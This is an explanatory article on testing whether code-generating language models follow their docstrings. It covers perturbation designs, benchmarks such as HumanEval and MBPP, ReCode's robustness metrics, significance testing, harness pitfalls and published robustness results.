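# Docstring and Comment Perturbations: Testing Whether Code Models Read Their Specifications

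## What the test asks and what it changes

A code model is a language model that writes computer programs, usually from a prompt that mixes English with code. In Python, the English is normally in a docstring, the text just below a function's first line that describes what the function should do. A docstring perturbation test measures how much the model's program depends on that text. The tester makes a controlled change, called a perturbation, to a problem's description or comments, keeps the rest of the prompt fixed, and compares the resulting program with the one the model writes from the original prompt. Some papers call the original prompt "nominal".

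### One prompt and its parts

The prompt below is invented but follows the format of HumanEval, a widely used set of Python problems. The model has to finish the function.

```python
def count_long_words(text: str, limit: int) -> int:
    """Return how many words in text have more than limit characters.
    >>> count_long_words("a small red boat", 3)
    2
    >>> count_long_words("to be or not", 3)
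    0
    """
    # split on whitespace
    words = text.split()
```

| Part | Where it stands | What it gives the model |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | The whole first line | The name, the inputs and their types |
| Function name | `count_long_words` | The general idea, without the exact rule |
| Docstring prose | The sentence after the opening quotation marks | The exact rule: a word of exactly `limit` characters does not count |
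| Examples | The lines starting `>>>` and the results under them | Two worked cases; "red" and "not" have three letters and do not count |
| Inline comment | `# split on whitespace` | A note that Python ignores when it runs the program |
| Partial code | `words = text.split()` | The first step of a solution |

The specification consists of the parts that state what the code must do, mainly the prose. Adding the line `return sum(len(w) > limit for w in words)` completes the function correctly.

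A model could produce that line from the prose. It could also guess it from the names, since a function called `count_long_words` with an input called `limit` very probably compares lengths with the limit, and "greater than" is the obvious first choice. It could work out the rule from the examples, or, if it saw this exercise or a similar one in training, reproduce the solution it remembers. The comment and the half-written line narrow the options a little, but neither settles which words to count. The prose, the names, the examples and memory all lead to the same program, so passing the tests does not show that the model used the prose. Researchers use the term "surface cues" for features, such as the name, that suggest an answer to a model that has not used the description.

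Real prompts vary in how much of the task a reader could infer without the prose. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), which introduced HumanEval, includes a problem called `incr_list` that asks for a list with every element raised by one. A programmer could get it right from the name and the first example, which turns [1, 2, 3] into [2, 3, 4]. Another problem, named `solution`, asks for the sum of the odd elements in even positions. Its name gives no information, and the rule is hard to infer from the examples. In a third, the prompt contains a finished function, `encode_cyclic`, with inline comments, and the model must write the inverse. The docstring is thin, and the rule the model needs is in the code above it. An average over such problems mixes cases where the prose is redundant with cases where it is necessary.

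Prompts can also contain more than one function. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) lists helper functions and a partly written body as possible parts of a prompt, along with the description and the signature. A tester therefore has to list what each prompt contains before deciding what they can learn from changing the docstring.

### Reading, defined by behaviour

The test defines reading by a model's inputs and outputs, because nobody can observe a model reading directly. A model reads the specification to the extent that its output stays correct when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't, and changes correctly when the meaning changes.

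The first half of the test uses meaning-preserving changes, such as rewording the prompt above to "Count the words in text whose length exceeds limit". The same program is still correct and the same tests still apply. The second half uses meaning-changing edits, such as replacing "more than" with "at least". The phrase "a small red boat" should now give 3, because "red" counts, and the correct program needs `>=` instead of `>`.

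To make the definition more exact, let M(p) be the program the model produces from prompt p, and let T be a set of tests for the behavior p specifies.

- For every rewording p′ with the same meaning, M(p′) must pass T.
- For every edit p″ with a new meaning, M(p″) must pass a new set of tests T″, and the old correct program must fail T″.

The last condition is easy to forget. If no test contains a word of exactly `limit` characters, the old and new programs get the same score, so the score can't show whether the model followed the edit.

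The test needs both halves because a model could pass the first without using the docstring at all. Suppose a model writes the correct function from the name and signature alone. Rewording the docstring doesn't change its output, so it gets a perfect score on the first half, as a model that reads the docstring carefully would be expected to. The second half distinguishes the two because, after the edit to "at least", the model that ignores the docstring still writes `>` and fails.

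The second half can also miss failures. Suppose a model has learned to write `>=` for "at least" but falls back on `>` for "no fewer than". It passes if the tester happened to use "at least" in the edit. Rewording the edited prompt exposes the failure, so it makes sense to apply meaning-preserving changes to both versions of the task.

If the tester edits the prose but leaves the two examples unchanged, the prompt contradicts itself, and the result shows which source the model followed, which is a separate question. If the tester also updates the examples, a model that uses only the examples will pass. One way to avoid both problems is to choose examples that hold under either meaning. With a limit of 3, "a small blue boat" gives 3 whether the rule is "more than" or "at least", so only the prose distinguishes the two rules.

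Both halves of the test are older than today's code models. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) adapted behavioural testing from software engineering to build CheckList, a method for testing language systems by what they do. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) describes two of its test types: an invariance test, in which the answer should stay the same after a harmless change, and a directional expectation test, in which it should change in a particular way. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) made the related proposal that dataset builders make small edits by hand, typically ones that change the right answer. It recommended doing this without a model in the loop, because otherwise the edits may reflect that model's quirks. The warning still applies when one language model writes the perturbations for another.

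Under this definition, reading is a matter of degree and depends on which edits are tried. A model may follow changes to a boundary but miss changes to an error condition. The definition also does not cover what happens inside the model. If a meaning-changing edit makes the task harder, a failure is ambiguous, because the model may have used the prose and then written bad code. Swapping `>` for `>=` is a good edit partly because it adds almost no difficulty.

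### Three sources of problems

Most docstring tests start from existing benchmarks, because these come with prompts and tests ready to use.

HumanEval has 164 hand-written Python problems, each with a signature, a docstring and tests (7.7 per problem on average). The prompts are short. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (Akli, Cordy and colleagues, 2026) puts the average docstring at 231 characters. The *HumanEval* page in the documentation for EvalScope, an evaluation toolkit, puts the whole prompt at about 610 characters, including a line of instructions.

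MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems) contains 974 tasks that Austin, Odena and colleagues collected from crowdworkers for *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (2021). The description is usually a single sentence, and the prompt adds three tests written as `assert` statements. In the original set-up, the same tests also grade the answer, so they are an unusually strong cue.

*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) takes problems from the contest sites LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces, each marked with its release date, and grades answers on hidden tests. The model gets a full problem statement with sample inputs and outputs, which averages about 1,700 characters according to EvalScope's *Live-Code-Bench* page.

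These differences affect what a perturbation can do. MBPP is distributed without docstrings, so a tester who wants one has to add it. Its descriptions also omit the function name, and *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026) points out that strict tests then reject an otherwise correct function for having the wrong name. Test builders usually supply the name through the assertions. For example, *Distilled Continuous Diffusion Language Models Can Write Code in Few Steps---or One* (2026) feeds HumanEval's text to the model verbatim but joins each MBPP description to its first three assertions. Some MBPP descriptions are also ambiguous without the tests, so rewording them tests little. Austin and colleagues cite a request to count the squares in a rectangle, and they produced a hand-checked subset of 426 problems because of such ambiguity. LiveCodeBench, by contrast, repeats information.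 Akli and colleagues observe that its descriptions, constraints and samples overlap, so a tester can delete a requirement in one place and leave it in another.

A model may also have already seen the answers. Chen and colleagues wrote HumanEval by hand because public code on GitHub already held solutions to problems from many other sources. HumanEval's problems have since spread there too. Matton, Sherborne and colleagues (2024), in *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets*, found every HumanEval prompt at least 43 times in public repositories. Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024), in *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, searched two open training collections and found matches for 12.2% and 18.9% of HumanEval's solutions, and for 3.6% and 20.8% of MBPP's. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that some recent models write out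 HumanEval problems and solutions that were not in their input.

LiveCodeBench dates each problem so that testers can keep only those published after a model's training data ends. Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, notes that the latest release stops at April 2025, which leaves no clean portion for models trained on later data. Kadam also treats HumanEval and MBPP as saturated, meaning that strong models now pass nearly everything. Saturation makes a benchmark useless for ranking strong models, but it is less of a problem for a perturbation test, which requires original prompts that the model solves. Memorisation is a bigger problem here, because a model that recalls the solution can produce it without using the docstring.

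### Pass@1

The usual score is pass@1, the share of problems on which the model's single answer passes all the tests. If a model solves 123 of HumanEval's 164 problems, its pass@1 is 75%.

It belongs to a family of measures called pass@k, the probability that at least one of k answers is correct. Chen and colleagues estimate it by drawing n answers per problem, counting the c that pass, and averaging this quantity over all problems:

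pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, so the fraction is the chance that k answers picked from the n are all wrong. With k = 1, the fraction becomes (n − c)/n and pass@1 is c/n, so a problem with 15 passing answers out of 20 scores 0.75. As a shortcut, many studies, including *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026), generate one answer per problem with greedy decoding, in which the model always picks its most probable next piece of text. Each problem then scores 0 or 1, and one HumanEval problem changes the total score by 0.6 percentage points.

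A large k would hide a model's failure to read its specification. A model that took account of an edited docstring in only one answer out of ten would almost certainly produce a correct program at least once in a hundred tries, so its pass@100 would look excellent. Even pass@1 can hide the effect of an edit, because it is an average. If ten problems break and ten others start working, the score stays the same. This is one reason some studies add a worst-case measure that credits a problem only if the model solves every perturbed version of it.

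### What depends on the answer

Makers of AI coding tools advise programmers to guide them with both names and descriptions. Microsoft's guidance for its VS Code editor recommends meaningful function names because they help the AI write the right function body, and comments for details that don't fit in the name. GitHub advises users of its Copilot assistant to state specific requirements, use descriptive names and comment their code. When the name and the comment agree, programmers don't need to know which one the model followed.

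Whether a model reads the docstring matters when a requirement appears only there. Suppose a team decides that `count_long_words` should include words whose length equals the limit, edits the docstring and asks the model for a new version. The name is still accurate, so it doesn't reveal the change. If the model relies on the name, the team gets the old function with a new docstring. The code runs without error, and the mismatch may go unnoticed until someone counts by hand. The same failure can cost money if the function is `transfer_funds` and the model ignores a docstring that forbids negative amounts.

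Some developers now want to give the text far more authority. *Spec-Driven Development* (Piskala, 2026) describes treating the specification as the primary product and generating code from it or checking code against it. GitHub's *Spec-driven development with AI* calls specifications "the shared source of truth" and tells developers to go back to them when something does not make sense. With this approach, correcting a specification helps only if the code then reflects the correction.

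Functions in ordinary code often have little or no docstring. In the repository benchmark *ReCUBE* (2026), 54.4% of the functions have no docstring and another 27.5% have a single line, so a model has to infer the behaviour from names and surrounding code. Relying on names is sensible there, but it can lead to errors when a docstring contains an exception that the function's name does not suggest.

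## Measures and controls to settle before running the test

The same outputs can give a drop of 5% or 30%, depending on how the tester counts them, so a tester who picks the measure after seeing the results can pick the more striking number. Some controls also need extra runs of the model, which are hard to add later because companies change the models behind their services.

### ReCode's three measures

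The best-known measures for this kind of test come from ReCode, a benchmark of more than 30 small changes to docstrings, function names and code. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ReCode*, made s randomly altered versions of each prompt for each type of change, with s = 5 in their main results. They credited a problem only if the model solved all s versions. With one answer per prompt and N problems, their measures are:

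- Robust Pass = (problems that pass on all s versions) / N
- Robust Drop = (pass@1 on the original prompts − Robust Pass) / pass@1 on the original prompts
- Robust Relative = (B + F) / N

B is the number of problems that pass on the original prompt but fail on at least one altered version. F is the number that fail on the original but pass on at least one altered version. Robust Drop is the worst-case drop.

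Robust Pass doesn't adjust for a model's original score, so a model that solves few problems scores low even if rewording never affects it. Robust Drop makes that adjustment but compares two totals, so a problem that fails originally and passes on all five reworded versions cancels out one that rewording broke. Robust Relative adds together changes in both directions, so a score of 20% doesn't show whether rewording helped or hurt. It also makes weak models look robust because they have few correct answers to lose. On HumanEval docstrings, GPT-J had the best Robust Relative of nine models (11%) but a Robust Drop of 70%. Wang and colleagues recommended reporting all three metrics.

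All three treat one failure in five the same as five in five. Rabbi, Ding and Yang (2025), in *A Multi-Language Perspective on the Robustness of LLM Code Generation*, added a "partial-case" pass, which requires success on only some of the versions.

Published performance drops depend partly on s, the number of randomly changed versions of each problem that a model must pass, so comparisons need to account for it. Wang and colleagues found that drops grew as they raised s from 1 to 10, and they chose five because the compute required grows in proportion to s. Their overall docstring score is stricter than s = 5 suggests, because it requires a pass on every version of ten different docstring changes. Seven of these changes are random and produce up to five versions each, while the other three produce one each, for a total of up to 38 distinct prompts per problem.

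### How much of a worst-case drop is noise

Suppose a tester gives a model 100 problems, rewords each one five times and takes one answer per prompt. The tester then runs the unchanged prompts five times, and both sets of runs average 60 passes.

| Result | Problems out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Pass on the original prompt | 60 |
| Pass on a rewording, average of five | 57 |
| Pass on all five rewordings | 42 |
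| Pass on all five runs of the unchanged prompt | 50 |

The average drop is (60 − 57)/60, or 5%, and the worst-case drop is (60 − 42)/60, or 30%. But even the unchanged prompt has a worst-case drop of (60 − 50)/60, or about 17%. Sampling noise alone would therefore account for ten of the 18 problems that seem to fail under rewording. The other eight, about 13 of the 30 percentage points, are the evidence about wording. The fair comparison is between 50 and 42, because both count only problems passed five times in a row.

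Requiring five passes in a row magnifies small weaknesses. A problem that passes 95% of the time has only a 77% chance of passing five times in a row, and a 60% chance of passing ten. If 60 problems each had a 95% chance of passing and the other 40 had none, the average would be 57, as in the table, but only about 46 problems would pass all five times. A small loss of reliability spread evenly across problems can therefore look like serious damage to particular ones.

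Many studies try to avoid sampling noise with greedy decoding, by setting the temperature, a control on randomness, to 0. In practice, this does not guarantee the same answer twice. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Horace He and the AI company Thinking Machines Lab (2025) sent one request to a Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens (the pieces in which a model writes text), then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

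Thinking Machines traced the variation to the way servers process requests in batches. The size of a batch depends on how busy the server is, and it affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Because computers round as they add, a different order gives a slightly different sum, which can change the next token when two candidates are almost equally likely. When Thinking Machines used software that adds in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical. In a separate speed test, the best version of that software took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26. Testers can use such software on their own server but not on a commercial one.

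Differences in the code a model generates from run to run do not always affect its score. In *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 produced 6 to 11 different programs per experiment at temperature 0, but all were correct and differed only in details such as variable names and comments. In *Sharing State Between Prompts and Programs* (2025), by contrast, GPT-4.1's pass rate over five runs at temperature 0 had a standard deviation of 1 to 4 percentage points, depending on the method. The amount of noise depends on the model and the tasks, so it needs to be measured for each test.

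Rabbi and colleagues used one greedy answer for each of five altered prompts, arguing that repeated answers to one prompt mainly measure randomness in decoding. That is a good reason not to use repeated answers as the main result, but a tester still needs them to estimate how much randomness the main result contains. Akli and colleagues also used greedy decoding and stated that a rerun gives identical results, although two of their ten models were commercial services. They acknowledged that small flips might reflect output variance.

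Instead of using the worst-case measures, a tester can divide up the variation in scores. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) separates variation due to task difficulty from variation due to prompt wording. To separate wording from sampling noise as well, a tester needs several answers to each wording. Five wordings with five answers each means 25 answers per problem.

### Counting flips and testing for significance

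A flip is a problem that changes from pass to fail, or from fail to pass, when the prompt changes. Testers need to count both directions because they cancel out in pass@1. When Akli and colleagues made LiveCodeBench descriptions vaguer, an average of 43 problems per model went from pass to fail and 41 went from fail to pass, so the overall score barely changed.

The two counts are also what a paired significance test needs. McNemar's test ignores problems with the same result under both prompts and looks only at the flips. If the change made no difference, each flip would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. With b broken problems and c fixed ones, the exact two-sided p-value is

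p = 2 × [C(b + c, 0) + C(b + c, 1) + … + C(b + c, m)] / 2^(b + c)

where m is the smaller of b and c (if they are equal, p is 1). It gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if the change had no effect. In the invented example, the number of problems that pass five times running falls from 50 to 42. That net loss of eight could come about in several ways:

| Broken | Fixed | Net loss | p-value |
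|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 8 | 0.008 |
| 12 | 4 | 8 | 0.08 |
| 30 | 22 | 8 | 0.33 |

Only the first row would meet the usual threshold of 0.05. The wording in the third row could still matter, because McNemar's test detects only a net shift, and a change that breaks and fixes equal numbers of problems will always look insignificant. To catch such a change, the tester can count the flips between two sets of runs on the unchanged prompt and compare that count with the flips caused by the rewording. If the unchanged prompt produces 10 flips and the rewording produces 52, the wording matters even though the gains and losses nearly balance.

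The test must also require as many passes on the original prompt as on the rewordings. If the model has to pass only once on the original but five times in a row on the rewordings, noise alone would produce a "significant" drop.

Pairing and repetition make small effects much easier to detect. Sida Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, distinguishes prediction noise, which comes from a model giving different answers to the same question, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Averaging over repeated answers reduces only the first. For two models that each solve about half of HumanEval, he calculates the gap needed for p < 0.05:

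| Comparison | Gap needed, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer each | 11 |
| Paired, one answer each | 8 |
| Paired, averaged over many answers | 2–4 |

These figures are for pairs of models, but the same reasoning applies to one model with two versions of a prompt. A study that takes one answer per prompt on HumanEval will therefore often miss a five-point effect. Lowering the temperature can't replace averaging several answers per prompt. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, Sida Wang found about the same total noise at temperatures of 0.2 and 0.8, but at 0.2 more of it was data noise, which averaging can't remove.

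Most studies run many comparisons because they test several models and several kinds of change. Sixty tests at the 0.05 threshold would produce about three false positives on average even if no change had any effect. *Talking to Itself While Coding* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses the Holm correction to address this. The correction ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first that misses its threshold. With 60 tests, the smallest must be below about 0.0008, so a loss of eight problems with none gained (p = 0.008) would no longer count as significant. In the paper's larger set of 126 comparisons, 38 results survived the correction. The number of tests has to include any comparisons the tester ran but left out of the write-up.

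### Recording which source the model followed

In a cue conflict, two parts of the prompt call for different programs. Marking the output right or wrong against the docstring throws away most of the information. Suppose the function is still `count_long_words` but its docstring now reads "Return how many words in text have fewer than limit characters", and the prompt contains no examples. The tester needs two sets of tests, one for each meaning:

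| Condition in the output | Docstring's tests | Name's tests | What to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| `len(w) < limit` | Pass | Fail | Followed the docstring |
| `len(w) > limit` | Fail | Pass | Followed the name |
| `len(w) <= limit` | Fail | Fail | Neither; inspect by hand |

The last program probably comes from a model that used the docstring but made a mistake at the boundary. Ordinary scoring would group it with the second program, which ignores the docstring. Two models could each pass the docstring's tests on 70 of 100 conflicts but behave very differently on the other 30, if one mostly wrote the program the name describes and the other just wrote buggy code.

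The tests for the name should check only what the name implies. "Long" doesn't settle whether a word of exactly `limit` characters counts, so those tests should leave such words out. The tester also needs to run the same docstring under a neutral name, such as `f`, to see how often the model solves the task when the name doesn't contradict the docstring. A model may also point out the contradiction or ask which version the user wants, and the tester should count those responses separately.

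### Irrelevant text and matched baselines

An edit that adds text changes the prompt's length as well as its meaning. To separate the two effects, the tester can put irrelevant text of the same length in the same place. Pan and colleagues did this in a study that placed comments from a stronger model at the start of a weaker model's answer. Random text of the same length lowered pass@1 by 17.9 percentage points on average.

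They also used real comments written for a different problem, which keep the form of a comment but have the wrong content. Their tightest control changed one step of a correct comment so that it described a wrong solution, while keeping the length, line count and confident tone. This altered 2.3 of about 10 lines on average, and they checked 50 of the altered comments by hand. The same approach suits docstrings, because an edit that changes one requirement and little else leaves few other explanations for a change in the output.

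The baseline must cover the same problems as the altered prompts. Some edits are impossible on some problems (a tester can't delete a constraint that isn't there), and the problems that remain may be easier or harder than average. In Pan and colleagues' study, Qwen3-8B solved 70.8% of problems when given correct comments from a Gemini model, against 39.2% of the full set without comments. But correct comments existed only for problems the Gemini model had solved, and Qwen3-8B solved 53.6% of those without comments, so the real gain was about 17 points rather than 32.

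A matched baseline doesn't guarantee that the score can change much. If a model solves 3% of a set of problems, no edit can lower its score by more than three percentage points. Pan and colleagues gave this as a reason not to rely on their finding that comments from failed solutions had no effect.

### Checking that a change kept the meaning

If a "rewording" changes what the function should do, a failure on it is not evidence against the model. The most direct check is to ask people. Wang and colleagues had five annotators who knew Python score 150 pairs of original and altered prompts, 100 from MBPP and 50 from HumanEval. The annotators gave each pair 0 if the meaning had totally changed, 0.5 if it had slightly changed and 1 if it was exactly preserved. For 90% of the pairs, at least three of the five chose "exactly preserved".

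Separately, annotators rated how natural individual prompts looked. The originals scored 0.92 on both benchmarks, while the altered prompts scored 0.75 on HumanEval and 0.80 on MBPP, mainly because of artificial typos. The annotators often disagreed. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and reaches 1 when everyone agrees, averaged 0.52 for meaning and 0.36 for naturalness on the altered prompts.

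Having 90% of altered prompts keep their meaning is less reassuring for a worst-case measure than for an average. If one altered prompt in ten changed the meaning, at random, about 41% of problems would have at least one faulty prompt among five. The true effect is probably smaller, since a slightly changed description may still call for the same program, but bad rewordings could still cause some of the drop in a worst-case score. For example, one of ReCode's illustrations changes "words which are at least 4 characters long in a string" to "words which equal at least 4 character long in a chain".

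That example also shows the limits of protecting identifiers. Wang and colleagues used tree-sitter, a code parser, to list the function, variable and type names in each prompt and its reference solution, then barred their editing tools from changing those words. This prevents errors such as turning "a list a[][]" into "a list [a][]". The list doesn't cover ordinary English words with a technical meaning, such as "string", so a tester should add these by hand.

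Language models can check far more prompts than people can. Akli and colleagues had GPT-5-mini write 3,651 altered prompts and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B judge whether each one followed the rules for its type of change. Using a different model as judge lowers the risk that it will miss the writing model's errors. Three researchers then rated a sample of 100 and agreed with the judge on 97% of decisions about the rules and 86% about naturalness.

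The 97% figure needs some caution. The judge approved at least 85% of prompts in every group, and nearly all of them in most groups, and two raters who usually say yes will agree often whether or not they catch the bad cases. The researchers also kept refining their instructions to GPT-5-mini until the judge's approval rate passed 85%, so that rate is not an independent measure of quality. Both models were also among the ten that the study tested. A judge that is not under test would be safer, and including deliberately faulty rewordings would show whether it rejects them.

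Automatic similarity scores are a weaker check. Wang and colleagues used a model to convert the original and altered text into numbers, then measured how close those numbers were. Docstrings averaged 0.93, but changing the capitals in one function name gave a misleadingly low score of 0.21. Misleadingly high scores matter more here, because replacing "more than" with "at least" barely changes the sentence but changes which program is correct.

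### Test harnesses that break when a function changes its name

A test harness is software that extracts the model's code, runs it and checks the results. If a prompt renames `count_long_words` to `countLongWords` and the harness still calls the old name, Python raises an error and the harness records a failure, even though the model followed the prompt. Wang and colleagues replaced the name everywhere in the prompt, including the docstring, and the harness has to make the same replacement.

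Published renaming effects are worth checking for this fault. Akli and colleagues' vaguer prompts sometimes renamed functions, while their tests and harness stayed "untouched". Claude Sonnet 4 scored 96.3% on HumanEval with vaguer wording and the original names, and 89.0% when the names changed too. They interpret such losses as a sign that models use names to recall solutions, but a harness that still called functions by their old names would also lower scores. The share of Claude's programs that ran successfully hardly changed (98.2% on the original prompts and 97.6% with the new names), which makes a harness fault less likely in its case. For GPT-5-mini that share fell from 97.6% to 91.5%, so its error messages would be worth reading.

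Before testing any model, testers can rename the function in each reference solution and run the solution through the harness. Every solution should pass. Testers should also read a sample of rejected answers from both the original and the altered prompts. An audit of rejected programs during work on *PerfArena* (2026), a benchmark of how efficiently AI-written programs run, led to 21 fixes to the answer checker and the code that extracts programs from responses. Faults like these can bias a perturbation test if they affect one version of the prompt more than the other. For example, a reworded prompt might lead a model to show a short illustration before its solution, and a harness that takes the first block of code would then grade the illustration.

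## Rewording the docstring without changing its meaning

The simplest test rewords the docstring without changing the task, then runs the same tests again. Most of the models that researchers tried in 2022 failed badly, but how badly depends on what the researchers changed, how much of it they changed and how they scored the results.

### ReCode's ten changes

Wang and colleagues included ten docstring changes in ReCode, all of which alter the docstring's sentences and leave the signature alone. Another ReCode change turns docstrings into comments, but they class it as a format change because the words stay the same. The examples below come from one MBPP task, which is to pick out every word of four or more characters in a string. The last two columns give the worst-case drop for CodeGen-16B-mono, a 16-billion-parameter model from 2022 that Salesforce trained further on Python.

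| Change | Example | Versions per problem | Drop on HumanEval | Drop on MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | "ar leasy 4 characters" | 5 | 38% | 31% |
| Swapped letters | "at elast 4 chraacters" | 5 | 32% | 25% |
| Random capitals | "fUnctiOn to find All woRds" | 5 | 42% | 35% |
| Spaces added or removed | "words w hichare at least" | 5 | 42% | 29% |
| Synonym added | "to find discover all words" | 5 | 26% | 29% |
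| Synonym substituted | "in a chain" for "in a string" | 5 | 34% | 43% |
| Word endings changed | "Writes a functions to found all word" | 5 | 12% | 2% |
| Past tense | "which was at least" | 1 | 0% | 1% |
| Future tense | "which will be at least" | 1 | −2% | 2% |
| Back-translation | "all words in a string at least 4 characters long" | 1 | 20% | 5% |

Back-translation translates the docstring into German and back into English, which usually gives a fluent paraphrase. Synonym substitution takes its replacements from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning but does not identify which meaning a word has in a given sentence.

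CodeGen-16B-mono solved 50 of HumanEval's 164 problems from the original prompts, a pass@1 of 0.305. It solved only 21 (0.128) under every version of all ten changes, a worst-case drop of 58%. The average drop for a single type of change is much smaller, at 24%, so reporting only one of these figures could give a very different impression of the model.

The other eight models did no better as a group, with overall docstring drops of 47% to 76% on HumanEval. Larger size did not help much. The 2-billion-parameter version of CodeGen-mono dropped 47%, the 6-billion version 60% and the 16-billion version 58%. On MBPP, the drops across all nine models ranged from 57% to 91%.

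### Damaged letters and changed phrasing

Typos lowered performance on HumanEval by 38% and back-translation by 20%, but these figures aren't directly comparable, because the model had to solve each problem with all five sets of typos but with only one back-translation. A single set of typos would lower performance by between about 8%, if each set broke different problems, and 38%, if all five broke the same ones. Back-translation's 20% falls within this range, so we can't tell from the HumanEval figures whether typos or rephrasing does more harm. On MBPP, typos do more harm, since a single set must lower performance by at least about 6%, compared with 5% for back-translation.

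The seven changes with five versions each are easier to compare. Changing the word endings produces terrible English but leaves most of each word intact, and it lowered CodeGen's performance by only 12% on HumanEval and 2% on MBPP. The four changes that damage words or their spacing lowered it by between 25% and 42%. The drop from random capitals is the most surprising, because every word is still there and people can read it easily. A likely explanation is that a common word such as "function" is often a single token, whereas "fUnctiOn" splits into several fragments that rarely occur together in training data. Bad grammar seems to have reduced CodeGen's performance much less than unfamiliar fragments did.

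The amount of damage also matters. ReCode gave each character a 5% chance of a typo but a 35% chance of becoming a capital. In a HumanEval docstring of average length, even the 5% rate can produce up to a dozen typos. A test with two typos per docstring would be closer to ordinary carelessness and would presumably cause a smaller drop in performance.

Synonym substitution was the most damaging change on MBPP, at 43%. Some of that damage must come from bad synonyms, such as "chain" for "string", which make the text describe a different program.

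Two failures illustrate these percentages. The task in HumanEval's `truncate_number` problem is to return the decimal part of a number, and CodeGen-16B-mono solved it with `number - int(number)`. After typos turned the request into "Retuxn the decimal pert of the number", the model added the whole part back on, so its function returned the original number, even though the prompt still contained an intact example in which 3.5 gives 0.5. InCoder-6B, a smaller model, failed on a paraphrase that reads better than the original. The original request was to check whether all the numbers "are different from each other are not", where the second "are" is presumably a slip for "or". Back-translation produced a clean request to check whether all the numbers differ, and InCoder replaced `==` with `!=`, which reverses every answer.

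A drop of zero can also hide failures. CodeGen-16B-mono still solved 50 problems when docstrings were put in the past tense, but ReCode's Robust Relative score shows that 12 results changed, with six problems newly failed and six newly solved. The same calculation for back-translation gives 14 newly failed and four newly solved. McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.03, so that 20% drop is probably real, but it is based on a net loss of ten problems.

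### Paraphrases for GitHub Copilot

GitHub Copilot, a commercial product, showed the same weakness as the research models in ReCode. In *On the Robustness of Code Generation Techniques*, Mastropaolo, Pascarella and colleagues (2023) asked Copilot to write 892 Java methods from their original Javadoc descriptions, Java's equivalent of docstrings. They then reworded the descriptions without changing their meaning, some by hand and some with automatic paraphrasing tools. Copilot recommended different code in about 46% of cases.

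Code that differs can still be correct, so the effect on correctness is more relevant. Mastropaolo and colleagues put it at about 28% in either direction. Some paraphrases therefore helped, as one would expect if the original descriptions, which developers wrote for other developers, were not always the clearest.

### Changes that programmers recognise

Few people type "fUnctiOn to find All woRds", so results like ReCode's may not apply to ordinary use. In *NLPerturbator*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) tried to find out which changes occur in practice. They drew up 25 categories of change from 43 papers and their own experience, then asked practitioners whether each one was natural and could happen when someone uses a language model to write code. Of the 57 people who replied, 52 had used models this way.

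The practitioners accepted eighteen categories, including stray spaces, repeated words, missing letters, missing prepositions, keyboard typos, switches between active and passive voice, synonyms, rephrased sentences and requests turned into questions. They rejected seven others, including randomly shuffled letters and one of ReCode's ten changes, the insertion of a synonym next to the original word. Most respondents (86.5%) also thought that several kinds of change could occur in one prompt, so the researchers added the three combinations they mentioned most often, all of which involve a keyboard typo.

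Chen, Li and colleagues then checked every altered prompt by hand and rewrote the faulty ones before testing any model. On average, their software worked as intended in 94.0% of HumanEval prompts and 96.7% of MBPP prompts, but it handled synonyms badly. Only 21.3% of HumanEval prompts and 41.2% of MBPP prompts with substituted synonyms looked natural. In a prompt about the product of a number's odd digits, for example, the software replaced "odd" with "queer" because WordNet lists them as synonyms.

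They tested six open models with 6 to 15.5 billion parameters, sampled 15 answers per prompt at a temperature of 0.2, and reported ordinary pass@1. The table shows the six-model average for some of the changes.

| Prompt | HumanEval pass@1 | MBPP pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 31.8% | 47.1% |
| Extra space inside a word | 30.0% | 46.6% |
| Keyboard typo | 30.1% | 45.7% |
| Extra capital letter | 31.5% | 47.1% |
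| Synonym substituted | 31.2% | 46.3% |
| Sentence rephrased | 30.0% | 46.4% |
| Request turned into a question | 30.3% | 44.2% |
| Average of all 21 changes | 30.9% | 46.2% |

The synonym figures are recalculated from the six models' individual scores, because the averages printed in the paper (18.3% and 27.7%) don't match those scores and would wrongly suggest a collapse. The average decrease of 4.8% to 6.1% in the paper's abstract is also easy to misread, because it covers only one change, turning the request into a question. Over all 21 changes, the average relative decrease is about 3% on HumanEval and 2% on MBPP.

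These effects are much smaller than ReCode's. One reason is that the score is an average over 15 answers, so a single failure doesn't make the whole problem count as failed. Another is that the edits are lighter. In the published examples of the "extra capital letter" change, only one letter is different. InCoder-6B appears in both studies and gives some idea of how much these differences matter. With typos, it lost 36% of its solved HumanEval problems in ReCode, which used five versions and a strict count, and about 16% of its pass@1 in *NLPerturbator*. After people corrected the synonyms by hand to fit the sentence, substitution lowered the average score by only about 2%, so bad synonyms may have caused much of the damage in ReCode.

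Even when the average effect is small, individual failures can annoy a user. One HumanEval problem asks how many distinct characters a string contains "regardless of case". StarCoder, the largest of the six models, solved it by converting the string to lower case. When the prompt repeated the word "it", StarCoder left out the conversion, even though the requirement had not changed. WizardCoder gave the opposite of the right answer to a question about odd and even numbers after "Write a python function" became "Can you write a python function".

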